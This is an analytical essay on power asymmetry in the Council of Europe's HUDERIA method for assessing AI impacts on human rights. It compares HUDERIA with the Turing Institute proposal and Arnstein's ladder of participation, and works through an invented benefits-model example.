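# Power asymmetry between AI deployers and affected people in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology

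## What HUDERIA is and why the imbalance of power matters to it

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an artificial intelligence (AI) system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) adopted the method on 28 November 2024. Public bodies and companies can choose to use it. The *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) describes HUDERIA as guidance without legal effect and lets users reorder its parts or apply only some of them.

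The public body or company that uses an AI system (the deployer) usually also supplies the team that assesses the system. The people whose rights the system may affect (the affected persons) take part if that team brings them in.

HUDERIA accompanies a treaty on the same subject, known for short as the Framework Convention, which the Council opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Chapter V of the Convention sets a baseline for managing the risks and impacts of AI. States that join may use or adapt HUDERIA to meet that baseline, or choose another method. The Council also says that HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the treaty, so a state does not breach the Convention merely because its agencies skip a HUDERIA step.

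The treaty has been slow to enter into force. It needs ratification by five states, including at least three Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In April 2026 the Council's director general for human rights was still urging governments to ratify it. The European Union did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state of the Council and cannot bring the treaty into force by itself. Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified the treaty, according to entries up to June 2026 in the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

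### The four elements

An assessment normally starts with the Context-Based Risk Analysis, or COBRA. The assessing team describes the system's purpose, data and surroundings, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, and maps the possible impacts on each affected group. It rates each impact on four variables: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long), reversibility (how far those people could return to their previous situation) and probability. The team then classifies the system, since a low-risk one may need no further work and one that is incompatible with human rights should go no further. To help make that judgement, the team uses a set of "zero questions", such as whether existing technology would solve the same problem better.

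The Stakeholder Engagement Process (SEP) has five steps. The team analyses who has a stake in the system, reflects on its own social position, sets objectives for the engagement, picks a method and carries it out. The stated purpose is to better inform the rest of the assessment, and the team may choose to skip the whole process.

In the Risk and Impact Assessment, the team re-examines the harms identified in COBRA, using whatever it learned from the engagement. It works out how each harm could happen, looks for harms it missed, and rates them all again on the same four variables.

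The Mitigation Plan records what the organisation will do about each harm and who is responsible. The Council ranks avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring the people harmed, and finally compensating them. Where appropriate, the plan also sets out the remedies available to affected persons. The team should repeat the exercise as the system and its surroundings change, until the system is retired.

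### What the imbalance consists of

The Council's example of a heavily exposed group is people of low socioeconomic status who face an AI model that allocates public benefits. Suppose an agency is about to introduce such a model. It chose the model's purpose, such as speeding up claims or catching overpayments, before any assessment began. The agency or its supplier holds the training data, the test results and the contract. The agency also pays for the assessment and sets its timetable, so it decides whether there is money to interview claimants and whether the interviews happen while the design can still change. After the assessment, the agency decides whether to change the model, launch it as is or drop it.

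A claimant has none of these ways to exert influence. Many claimants will not know that the model exists, so they cannot ask to take part in assessing it. Claimants also cannot go elsewhere, because no other agency pays the benefit.

These advantages add up. A claimant who gets a late invitation to the project and the agency's own summary of it can comment only on what the agency chose to disclose, and only on features that are still practical to change.

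There are still decent reasons to let the deployer run the assessment. It knows the system and has the authority to change it, and an outsider without access to the data or the engineers would probably produce a weaker technical analysis. But the deployer is also judging a project that it wants to go ahead. Even a conscientious team acting in good faith can miss a harm that none of its members has ever had reason to fear.

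The 2024 Methodology expresses concern about the situation just described but never uses the phrase "power asymmetry", which is an outside label for it. It refers to "affected persons" and never uses "rights-holder", the term in the earlier and more detailed design by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

The imbalance of power comes up most directly in HUDERIA's stakeholder analysis. The Council of Europe advises teams to consider including the views of people at disproportionate risk, people particularly vulnerable to harm, and those with "particularly limited ability to influence how the system is designed and used". It gives marginalised and underrepresented groups as examples. Limited influence is therefore a reason to include people, whatever the size of the expected harm. On that reading, the benefit claimants qualify even if the agency expects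 its model to make few mistakes.

In the next step of the SEP, the assessors apply the same concern to themselves. They ask how far their personal characteristics, work background and institution "represent sources of power and advantage", or else of marginalisation, and how this affects their ability to identify the people concerned and understand the impacts. This step treats power as something that limits what assessors notice. An official who has never depended on a benefit payment may not think to ask what happens to a household when the payment stops for three weeks.

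In the part of the Mitigation Plan on remedies, the Council warns of a "significant imbalance in access to, understanding of, or control over information" between the parties involved in a system's life. It traces the imbalance to the technical complexity and opacity of some AI systems and to their reliance on data. It recommends documenting the system and informing affected persons so that they can use the information to contest a decision. This advice is sound but limited, because complexity is only part of the reason claimants know so little. An agency can keep even a very simple scoring rule secret, and if it publishes everything, it can still make every decision alone.

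No comparable passage deals with who sets the system's purpose or who makes the final decision. The Council leaves the final choice of engagement process to the authorities or the project team, and it provides for input from affected people on the ranking of harms "if and as appropriate". The zero questions reopen whether the system should exist, but the assessing team answers them. On the whole, the Methodology treats the imbalance as a gap in the assessors' knowledge that engagement can help fill, and it does much less to take decisions away from the deployer.

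### From the Turing proposal to the 2026 guidance

HUDERIA goes back to the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which the Council ran from 2019 to 2021. CAHAI's Policy Development Group had an outline for an impact assessment and mandated the Alan Turing Institute to make it usable. The institute submitted its design, the Turing proposal, in September 2021 and published it in February 2022. CAHAI's successor, the CAI, adopted the shorter Methodology in November 2024.

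The Methodology is intentionally general. The committee reserved the practical material, such as question lists and examples of engagement methods, for a companion called the HUDERIA Model, which it planned to adopt in 2025 but only partly finished. At its last plenary, in November 2025, the CAI adopted the resources for COBRA as a non-binding tool and sent them to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, "to be taken note of", according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025).

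On 25 February 2026, the ministers' deputies "took note" of the HUDERIA Model, according to the one-sentence formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). A news item about the same meeting, also headed *HUDERIA Model* (2026), uses "approved" instead. The formal wording is the better guide, and it is weaker, because a body can take note of a text without endorsing its content. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page also uses "approved", both for the COBRA resources and for the ministers' decision on the Methodology of 26 February 2025, so the word there does not prove formal endorsement. The guidance remains voluntary under either wording.

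The 2024 text refers to three sets of detailed resources for the SEP: questions for judging how much weight each group should get, factors for setting the objectives and level of engagement, and examples of methods. None had been adopted when the CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. The job passed to a new body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), and the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026.

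CDNET discussed a draft at its first plenary in April 2026, with help from David Leslie, the Turing proposal's lead author. According to the official French record, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), members liked the approach. Some wanted more on what sets AI apart from other technologies, and there were calls for more attention to people whom a system affects only indirectly. Others suggested that teams should use stakeholders' comments at every stage. The committee invited written comments until 29 May and decided to examine a revised draft by written procedure.

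CDNET met the deadline. At its second plenary, from 21 to 23 October 2026, it adopted the component on stakeholder engagement and another on roles and responsibilities in AI projects, the Council of Europe reported. For almost two years before that, organisations following HUDERIA had an outline of the SEP's five steps but little official help with carrying them out. The tools for desk-based risk analysis were available eleven months before the stakeholder engagement component.

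### Who had a say in the drafting

Affected people can also gain or lose influence earlier, when the rules for involving them are written. Governments decided the content of these texts. The 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states drafted the Framework Convention, while companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Center is one of the civil society groups that followed the negotiations.

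CAIDP writes in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that it and its allies worked closely with the Council on the treaty from the start. This can mean anything from sending in proposals to attending the meetings where delegates settle the wording.

Under CDNET's rules, each member government has one vote. Civil society organisations can attend as observers, at their own expense and without a vote. At the April 2026 plenary the committee admitted 34 organisations as observers. Several represent the interests of people whom AI systems may harm: the European Trade Union Confederation, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, the European networks of equality bodies and of human rights institutions, and a Canadian-based monitor of AI in immigration. The International Chamber of Commerce and the standards bodies ISO and IEC were also admitted, so the observers represent the interests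 of deployers as well as those of affected people.

One application shows how much power governments have over admission. Türkiye objected to admitting the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee closed the application on 16 April in line with that objection. The Netherlands had it reopened the next day. The members could not agree unanimously to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed the decision until June. The network's admission remained pending while the other 34 applicants took their seats.

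The Council has meanwhile put considerable effort into the people who will run the assessments. About 90 people attended its first HUDERIA training course in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe. They came from ministries of justice, data protection authorities, ombudsperson institutions, security services and parliaments. At a later expert meeting in February 2026, described in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, participants discussed private-sector views on the Model and a study of what companies need from it. CDNET must also analyse the needs of HUDERIA's "user groups" by the end of 2027. In the Methodology, a HUDERIA user is someone who carries out an assessment.

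## Deciding whether and whom to engage, and examining the team's own position

A HUDERIA team decides whether to hear from any affected persons before it chooses which ones. It makes the first decision during triage, at the end of COBRA, normally from its own files. The Council of Europe suggests drawing on the project's business case, proof of concept or charter, as well as collaboration and, if necessary, desk research.

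The team uses this material to rate scale, scope, reversibility and probability. If the harms look insignificant or unlikely, neither the SEP nor the rest of the assessment goes ahead. If the potential impacts are serious, engagement "may be justified" but is not required. The Council also lets each authority or project team decide how to combine the four variables.

Because of this order, the team's view of the risk determines whether affected people are consulted, even though consultation is one of the few things that could show the team that its view is wrong. The problem is clearest with reversibility. The Council notes that judging it depends on knowledge of the people harmed. A benefits office may rate a suspended payment as easy to reverse because it pays the arrears once it finds the mistake. A claimant who lost a tenancy in the meantime would rate it differently, but triage may end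 the assessment before the team hears from them.

The Turing proposal includes a formula that makes it easy to see how much depends on the raters. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, calculate a risk index for each harm by adding three scores:

risk index = gravity (1 to 4) + number of people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)

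Suppose an invented city has 12,000 benefit claimants and uses a model to pick out claims for investigation. The number of people affected scores 1. If the team rates a wrongly stopped payment "serious" (2) and "possible" (2), the index is 5, which counts as low risk. If it rates the same event "critical" (3) and "likely" (3), the index is 7, which counts as high risk and changes the recommendation to comprehensive engagement throughout the project. On the proposal's scale, a serious harm temporarily degrades someone's dignity or integrity, while a critical harm does so in a significant and enduring way. Officials could honestly choose either rating, and people who have had a payment stopped are better placed to know which is right.

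Leslie and colleagues include a partial correction. Even for a low score, they recommend that the team check with experts and stakeholders whether the risk is acceptable. A team that answers "unsure" to a question, such as whether vulnerable groups are involved, should find out before continuing the project, with stakeholder input where appropriate.

### How much freedom the team has to skip engagement

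The Council of Europe introduces the SEP in weak terms: "The possibility to run this step can be considered". In a footnote, it calls the whole process "illustrative in nature" and leaves the final decision "up to the discretion of the authorities" or the project team.

Under the Turing proposal, the team should consult rights-holders and relevant organisations, such as civil society and human rights groups, even where the early analysis finds no potential harm to anyone's rights. The team carries out the first four steps of the SEP internally, as under HUDERIA, but in the fifth step it reviews those four with stakeholders, who can then challenge the list of affected groups and the team's account of its own blind spots. In the 2024 Methodology, the fifth step is "implementation", in which the team carries out the engagement it has planned.

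The Turing Institute has since moved some way towards allowing discretion over engagement. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Sustainability in Practice*, a training workbook for UK civil servants, that low-stakes applications may need less proactive engagement. They say involving affected communities should be "a significant consideration" in all cases, which is a weaker demand than requiring at least consultation.

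Binding law does little to fill the gap. Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires the states that join to adopt or maintain measures for managing AI risks. Those measures must take into account the perspectives of relevant stakeholders, in particular people whose rights may be affected, but only "where appropriate". A government could also argue that an agency has considered claimants' perspectives by reading a charity's report about them.

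Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using certain high-risk systems. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms those groups may suffer. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that deployers "could involve" representatives of those groups. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, so Recital 96 does not require deployers to involve them.

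The Act's history partly explains this. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) writes that the European Parliament obtained the assessment in a compromise, after the Commission's draft had failed to build fundamental rights properly into its risk-based model. Mantelero sees the Act as primarily a product safety law.

The duty has also been postponed. An amending regulation published in July 2026 moved the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Decisions on public benefits are on that list. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 27 is in section 3. A city that introduces a benefits model in early 2027 will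 therefore do so before the EU duty applies.

There are good reasons to leave the decision to the people running the project. Many AI systems have no significant effect on anyone's rights, and the Council wants to spare their owners an onerous process. A town hall that installs software to sort its incoming invoices, for example, has little to ask the public. Small organisations also have few staff for this work. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, cites the administrative burden on small and mid-sized firms as a reason for proportionate rules. HUDERIA also has to work alongside many different legal systems, some of which already have their own consultation rules. Finally, Leslie and colleagues warn in the Turing proposal that taking part can put vulnerable people at risk, in which case a civil society organisation might speak for them.

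These are good arguments for varying the amount of engagement, but much weaker arguments for having none, because a small inquiry takes little effort. A team that believes its system is harmless can ring two advice charities and a claimants' group, describe the system in plain terms and ask what could go wrong. If that takes an afternoon, the team can hardly claim it is too great a burden. Skipping the inquiry also saves the most effort for a team that knows least about the people concerned, and that team's low rating deserves the least trust.

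A reviewer can judge a decision to skip the SEP by its written record. A sound record lists the groups the team considered, the rating for each group, the evidence behind it, and the people outside the organisation who saw the rating before it became final. If the record contains only "Low risk, engagement not required", the reviewer has nothing to check that conclusion against.

### Working out who should be involved

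If the process goes ahead, the team starts with the stakeholder analysis. The Council's three priority groups (those at disproportionate risk, the particularly vulnerable and those with little influence) overlap, but a person may belong to only one of them. A claimant with irregular earnings may be at disproportionate risk of being wrongly flagged. A claimant with no savings may be no more likely to be wrongly flagged but will suffer more if it happens. A claimant who does not speak the official language may have average risk and some savings but no practical way to object.

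The Turing proposal offers a more detailed set of questions. The team asks which groups:

- already have interests in the field where the system will operate
- are most likely to feel its effects
- have the greatest need of its benefits
- hold the most power, and which the least
- have influence in the relevant communities or political processes, and whose influence is limited
- have rights that the system may touch
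- combine a legally protected characteristic with a vulnerability that comes from their circumstances

Leslie and colleagues want the answers to identify the groups that are most affected, most vulnerable and least influential. But their term for a group's weight, "salience", can also favour influential groups. The workbook cites a 1997 article by the management scholars Mitchell, Agle and Wood, who list power among the things that make managers pay attention to a stakeholder. Power remains one criterion in the workbook's own definition, under which a group can be salient because its interests or vulnerabilities are at stake, because its claims are urgent, or because it "can exercise influence on the project". A team that adds up points under that definition could rank the software supplier above the claimants. It is safer to keep two lists, one of those who can change the project and one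 of those who will bear the consequences of its mistakes, and to fill the places in the engagement from the second list first.

The invented city shows why the team needs to recruit deliberately for the second list. Of the city's 12,000 claimants, 2,400 belong to an ethnic minority. Suppose the model would wrongly flag 420 people for investigation, 252 of them from that minority.

| Group | Claimants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
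|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2,400 | 252 | 10.5% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 168 | 1.75% |
| All claimants | 12,000 | 420 | 3.5% |

A team that looks only at the overall error rate of 3.5%, which may seem tolerable, does not see that members of the minority are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city picks 15 claimants at random for a panel. Each has a 3.5% chance of being someone the model would wrongly flag, so the chance that the panel includes no such person is 0.965 to the power 15, or about 59%. Making the panel mirror the population, with exactly three minority members and twelve others, only lowers this to 58%. Drawing all 15 from the minority lowers it to about 19%. To bring the risk of missing these people below 5%, the city would need 85 claimants chosen at random, or 28 chosen from the minority.

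A representative sample is a reasonable way to learn what claimants in general think but a poor way to find a harm that affects only a few of them, so the team has to seek out the people at high risk. Recruiting only from the minority would also be a mistake, because 168 of the 420 are outside it and the model may flag them for other reasons.

Before launch, nobody knows whom the model will wrongly flag. The team can partly find out by running it on closed cases where the right answer is known, and by contacting people whom the city wrongly investigated under the old system. These people may share the circumstances that trigger the model's errors, such as an unusual household or earnings that change every week. Breaking the results down by ethnicity requires sensitive data, which has often been a legal obstacle. The Digital Omnibus now allows deployers in the EU to process such data to detect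 and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

Desk research will still miss groups the team has never heard of. In the Turing proposal, Leslie and colleagues recommend "snowballing", in which the team interviews the first people it identifies and asks them who else to talk to. If the final list contains only people the team had thought of at the start, the team probably stopped asking too early.

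### Positionality: how the team examines itself

The second step of the SEP, the positionality reflection, comes from standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding developed from the 1970s onwards. They argued that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that people low in a hierarchy can often see things about it that those higher up don't need to notice. For example, a cleaner has to learn the office manager's habits, but the manager can do the job without knowing how the cleaner gets to work. Social scientists use the related term "positionality" when they examine how their own backgrounds shape their research.

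The Council asks HUDERIA users what their sources of advantage or disadvantage are and how these affect what they notice. These two questions match those in the Turing workbook almost word for word.

The Turing proposal and the workbook give the team a matrix to fill in before it answers. The workbook divides it into four parts:

- personal characteristics, such as age, ethnicity, disability, religion, gender and first language
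- education, training and work history
- socioeconomic status, in childhood and now
- the institution and the team, including who has authority and whether members can raise objections

After each member has done this alone, the team discusses three questions from the Turing proposal: how their positions relate to those of affected people, which missing viewpoints would strengthen the assessment, and whether their position could lead them "to choose one option over another" when they assess the risks. The Council kept the search for missing viewpoints in 2024 but has no equivalent of the third question. This is a loss, because that question addresses motive as well as ignorance. An official can know that a model will harm some claimants and still lean towards a lower rating because the department has promised savings.

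In the workbook, civil servants practise on a fictional council that is planning an AI system to find sites for new housing. The people affected include a boy whose garden the system might mark as suitable for building, and a homeless transgender man for whom some of the proposed areas would be unsafe. Participants compare them with profiles of the council's project team and sort their observations under a drawing of a hot-air balloon. Hot air represents strengths, sandbags represent limitations, and a separate space lists missing viewpoints, which the team then aims to include through engagement. The profiles of two team members mention that a successful project could help their careers, which the team would miss if it reflected only on ethnicity and gender.

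If the team finds gaps in its own experience, it should change whom it invites. Suppose that nobody on the invented city's six-person team has ever claimed a benefit, and that four members report to the head of the fraud unit, who commissioned the model. The team's lack of experience with claiming benefits is a reason to invite people who have been investigated, including some whom the city cleared. The reporting line is a reason to have an advice charity run the interviews and to let someone outside the fraud unit rate the harms. *Engage Inclusively*, part of an online course from the Alan Turing Institute, likewise says that participation should fill gaps in a team's knowledge and lived experience.

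In the official order, the team analyses its stakeholders before it reflects on its own position, so the reflection comes too late to shape the initial stakeholder list. The team should therefore reopen the list afterwards. Better still, because HUDERIA allows the order to change, the team can hold a short reflection before triage, when its blind spots can do the most damage.

### Objections to the reflection

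The most basic objection is that the stronger party is examining itself. Officials who cannot see certain harms will struggle to list them. Defenders can reply that a team may know it lacks a kind of experience without knowing what that experience would teach it. For example, its members can easily establish that none of them has claimed the benefit in question. This reply covers only the gaps the team can name. The Turing proposal deals better with the others because it has the team discuss its position with stakeholders, who may notice what the team has left out. The Council suggests considering outside experts, for example in human rights law, but a lawyer can improve the legal analysis considerably and still know as little as the officials about living on benefits.

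The exercise can also expose sensitive information about staff. The matrix covers disability, religion and sexuality, and a junior employee may have to discuss the results in front of a manager. In a small team, the only member of a minority may become that group's unofficial spokesperson. Leslie and colleagues recognise part of the problem and say that teams should not disclose sensitive information about individuals when discussing their position with stakeholders. The same rule makes sense inside the team. Members can keep their matrices private and record only shared gaps, such as the absence of anyone who has lived in social housing. Teams can practise safely with fictional profiles, like those in the workbook, but they cannot find their own gaps this way.

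The strongest objection is that nobody has to act on the result. The Council says that the engagement should be consistent with the reflection and that the team should document it appropriately, but a team can record a gap and do nothing about it. In the workbook, Leslie and colleagues concede that teams that do not value inclusion may sidestep engagement. They add that a diverse team is unlikely to make much use of its members' insights if those from marginalised groups all hold junior posts without the authority to decide. The best reply is that an auditor, a journalist or a court can ask about a recorded gap. This depends on somebody outside the team seeing the record, and the Council asks for public communication of HUDERIA findings only "where appropriate". In social research, by contrast, scholars often publish their reflections so that readers can take them into account.

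In the workbook, Leslie and colleagues argue mainly from theory that because backgrounds shape judgement, people who examine their backgrounds should judge better. Whether the reflection changes decisions is an empirical question. The UK Ministry of Justice helped to test the workbook's activities, which is some evidence that officials can complete the exercise, but they could do so without changing whom they invite. A team can check for changes with almost no extra work by saving its invitation list and harm ratings before the reflection and comparing them with the versions it uses afterwards. If nothing has changed after several projects, the organisation should use the time to interview affected people instead.

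## Choosing how much influence affected people get, and acting on what they say

Once the assessing team knows whom to invite, it has to decide what those people will be able to change. The team records this as an engagement objective in the third step of the SEP. The Council of Europe wants the objective to explain how and why the team is engaging people. In the Turing proposal, Leslie and colleagues also want it to state how much influence people will have over the process and its results. Without that, a team can truthfully write "to hear claimants' views" as its objective and then ignore those views.

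In the invented city, a usable objective might be that claimants and the project team will decide together when the city may suspend a payment, and that the head of benefits will answer all other recommendations in writing within four weeks. Claimants could later hold the city to both promises.

### Four levels of influence

Leslie and colleagues offer four levels to choose from:

| Level | Who sets the agenda | Who decides | Typical methods |
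|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The team | The team | Letters, newsletters, public talks |
| Consult | The team | The team, after considering what people say | Surveys, short interviews |
| Partner | The team and participants together | The team and participants together | Focus groups |
| Empower | Largely the participants | Largely the participants, with the team's support | Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies, co-design |

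The city informs claimants if it tells them by letter that the model starts in September. It consults them if it asks whether its letter about investigations is clear, and then edits the letter as it sees fit. It partners with them if they can raise their own question, such as whether payments continue during an investigation, and the two sides agree on an answer. It empowers them if they settle that question themselves, with the help they need from officials. The biggest step is from consulting to partnering, because until then the city makes every decision itself.

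The right level of participation depends on the risks and on the gaps the team found in its positionality reflection. Leslie and colleagues recommend partnering or empowering for a system with a high risk score. In general, they recommend the deepest engagement that the project's scope and resources allow, and say that a team that has to compromise for lack of time or money should record why. The Council of Europe agrees that the risks should inform the level of participation, but its 2024 text names no levels, so a team that follows only that text could send out one survey and consider the step complete.

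### Arnstein's ladder

Leslie and colleagues took their levels from practical guides to public engagement, including one by the Local Government Association, a British association of councils. The idea of ranking participation by the power it transfers is older. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, set out eight rungs, using examples from US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for one of them, Model Cities. From the bottom, the rungs are:

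- manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to "educate" or "cure" people (nonparticipation)
- informing, consultation and placation, in which people may hear, speak or advise but officials keep the right to decide (tokenism)
- partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which people negotiate with officials, hold most of the votes or run the programme (citizen power)

The Turing levels correspond roughly to informing, consultation, partnership and the top two rungs combined. None corresponds to placation, where a panel can advise indefinitely but officials judge whether its advice is feasible. In the 2023 workbook, Leslie and colleagues describe a local authority that "empowers" residents through a citizens' jury, which drafts a roadmap for an AI system to improve public transport. They do not require the authority to follow the roadmap. If the authority can set it aside,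 the jury is closer to placation than to citizen power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) likewise places many supposedly participatory AI projects on the tokenistic rungs.

Arnstein also sets a more demanding standard for partnership. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the weak advisory role the city had planned for them and wrote a replacement, which the city copied word for word into its funding application. They got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their organisation, including money for its own technical staff. The city could not send a plan to its council until the residents had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. Members of a focus group normally have none of these powers or resources. Arnstein adds that about fifteen Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and that in all but one, angry residents had forced the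 city to do so. Under HUDERIA, the deployer decides whether to offer affected people a share of power.

Consultation is a lower rung, but it can still produce a useful result. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the programme switched to creating credit institutions. The consultation worked because the planners were willing to drop their idea.

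Another objection to the higher rungs is that an elected council already represents everyone. Arnstein attributes this argument to Daniel P. Moynihan and answers it with Adam Walinsky's example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, where 450,000 people had a single high school. Claimants face a similar problem, because if the invented city has 200,000 adults, its 12,000 claimants are 6% of them, and a council can lose all their votes and stay in office. This is a good reason to give claimants a share in decisions that mainly affect them, but not to let them set the whole benefits budget.

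### Matching the method to the level

In the fourth step, the team picks its methods. An online survey is cheap and reaches many people, but it misses those without internet access, and the team can prejudge the issue through the questions it asks. Arnstein gives the example of repeated surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, mostly without knowing what else they could have. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that a free health insurance plan was possible.

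A focus group provides more detail, and participants can raise issues the team had not considered. But Leslie and colleagues warn that it is hard to run, because people give in to group pressure and the more powerful participants can steer the discussion. Claimants are unlikely to speak freely with a fraud officer in the room.

A citizens' jury consists of 12 to 24 people who reflect the local population and deliberate for two to seven days. It works best on one clearly defined question, so whoever words the question has a lot of power. Leslie and colleagues say that a jury needs independent facilitation and may be too small to reflect the full range of opinion. A citizens' assembly, with dozens to thousands of members, can represent the public better and help the team plan later surveys and interviews. But it costs more to set up and maintain, and it has the same problems with group pressure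 and dominant members.

Juries and assemblies normally represent the general public, so they can leave out the people a system affects when those people are a small part of it. If the invented city draws 24 jurors at random from its adults, there is about a 23% chance that none of them is a claimant, and with 12 jurors the chance is about 48%. Such a jury can say what the public would accept, but to learn what a suspended payment does to a household, the city should reserve seats for claimants or recruit only claimants.

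Teams can combine methods, but Leslie and colleagues require at least one from the level stated in the objective. If the city has promised partnership, 3,000 survey responses are not enough, because the respondents had no part in choosing the questions or making the decision. The survey would usefully supplement a focus group whose members do have such a part.

This rule stops a team from promising partnership and then delivering a questionnaire, but the team can easily get round it by setting a low objective and meeting it in full. It can also choose a method that fits several levels, such as a focus group, which counts as either consulting or partnering. Leslie and colleagues' workbook even lists short interviews in public places under both. A reviewer should therefore ignore the method's name and ask who chose the questions and who had to agree to the decision.

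### Making it possible to take part

Officials are paid to attend engagement meetings, while a claimant may lose a day's wages by attending. Leslie and colleagues recommend compensation, childcare and transport. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, recommends also paying civil society groups, which often give their advice for free. The invitation should mention this support. Arnstein reports that most residents in Model Cities did not know they could reclaim the cost of babysitting and travel. A benefits agency should also check that the fee it pays claimants for taking part will not count as income and reduce their next benefit payment.

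Participants may need interpreters as well as materials in plain language. ECNL and SocietyInside add that facilitators can respond more readily to people who share their race or language, so the choice of facilitator matters too. Organisers also need to know which digital channels local people find easy to use. When Amsterdam tested the framework on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, some residents found WhatsApp and email easier than the city's existing channels. People without a smartphone will need letters, phone calls or a visit.

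Affected people need time to consider a system before they respond, which is easy to overlook. Claimants who first see an error rate at the start of a two-hour meeting can't do much with it before the meeting ends. Leslie and colleagues suggest explaining the system at a first meeting and returning to the same groups after they have had time to discuss it and organise. The Council of Europe recognises many of these barriers, but it also lists tight resources and timeframes among the factors that may shape the choice of method. A deployer that sets a short deadline can therefore cite that deadline as a reason for doing less.

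### The five criteria

The Council offers five criteria as optional guidance for the SEP. They come from the Danish Institute for Human Rights' 2020 guidance on assessing digital activities. Leslie and colleagues adapted them for the Turing proposal, and the Council later shortened them.

| Criterion | Council of Europe, 2024 | Turing proposal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement (in 2021, "participation") | Meaningful involvement in the relevant parts of the process | Meaningful participation at all stages, from planning to evaluation |
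| Equality and non-discrimination | Inclusive, gender-sensitive engagement that accounts for groups at risk | The same, with practical steps such as transport and suitable venues |
| Empowerment | Training and support for groups at risk, with attention to age and accessibility | Also time to organise, and independent legal and technical advice |
| Transparency | Adequate information for participants, and publication of findings where appropriate | Publication as far as possible, with reasons for holding anything back |
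| Accountability | Someone in the organisation responsible for each mitigation measure | Also enough time, money and staff to carry out the measures |

The most serious loss is independent advice, because claimants who depend on the supplier's engineer to explain the model can hardly dispute that engineer's figures. Arnstein likewise thought partnership works best when residents can hire and fire their own experts.

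### From advice to the Mitigation Plan

The two versions differ most in the fifth step, where only the Turing proposal has participants review the team's earlier work, including its choice of objective and method. Claimants could therefore object that the city is only consulting them when it should be negotiating. The team repeats the exercise during design, development and deployment, publishes the results in an accessible form and records how it has used people's feedback.

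The same difference appears in the Mitigation Plan. Leslie and colleagues ask the team and the affected people to compare their findings, decide which harms to deal with first and design the plan together, whereas the Council of Europe asks the team to do this with input from affected people "if and as appropriate".

Suppose claimants report that a suspended payment can lead to eviction. They want the city to keep paying until a caseworker has spoken to the person, while officials would rather pay arrears faster. The claimants' proposal ranks higher in HUDERIA's order of preference because it avoids the harm, while the officials' proposal repairs it afterwards. Claimants who help to write the plan can point this out before the choice is made. If they only supplied input, officials may read "claimants are worried about delays" in a summary and decide to pay arrears faster without hearing the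 objection.

Co-design still leaves the city with more power than claimants. The team alone states how much time and money it will commit, and Leslie and colleagues do not explain what happens if claimants and officials disagree. Partnership, as Arnstein defines it, includes an agreed way to resolve a deadlock.

Remedies give people a different kind of influence. Only a few claimants will sit on a panel, but anyone whose payment stops may need to challenge the decision. Existing law determines which legal remedies they have, and the Council's advice on informing affected people should help them use those remedies. The Turing proposal also calls for grievance mechanisms (complaints procedures run by the organisation itself), including for harms that the assessment failed to predict. This is valuable because teams often fail to foresee harms to the people they forgot to invite. However, a successful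 complaint may restore one household's payment without changing the model.

### How to recognise cosmetic engagement

Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can become a cosmetic tool for legitimising a project. Arnstein describes a meeting of this kind in New Haven, where officials presented 300 residents with a funding proposal that the residents had not helped to write. The official in charge told them that the meeting was itself participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on each item. An observer compared voting on items such as a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood.

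The residents could only vote on what officials had already chosen. An outsider can check for the same problem by comparing the questions the team prepared before the first meeting with those that participants discussed. If every question discussed was on the original list, participants probably had no say over the agenda.

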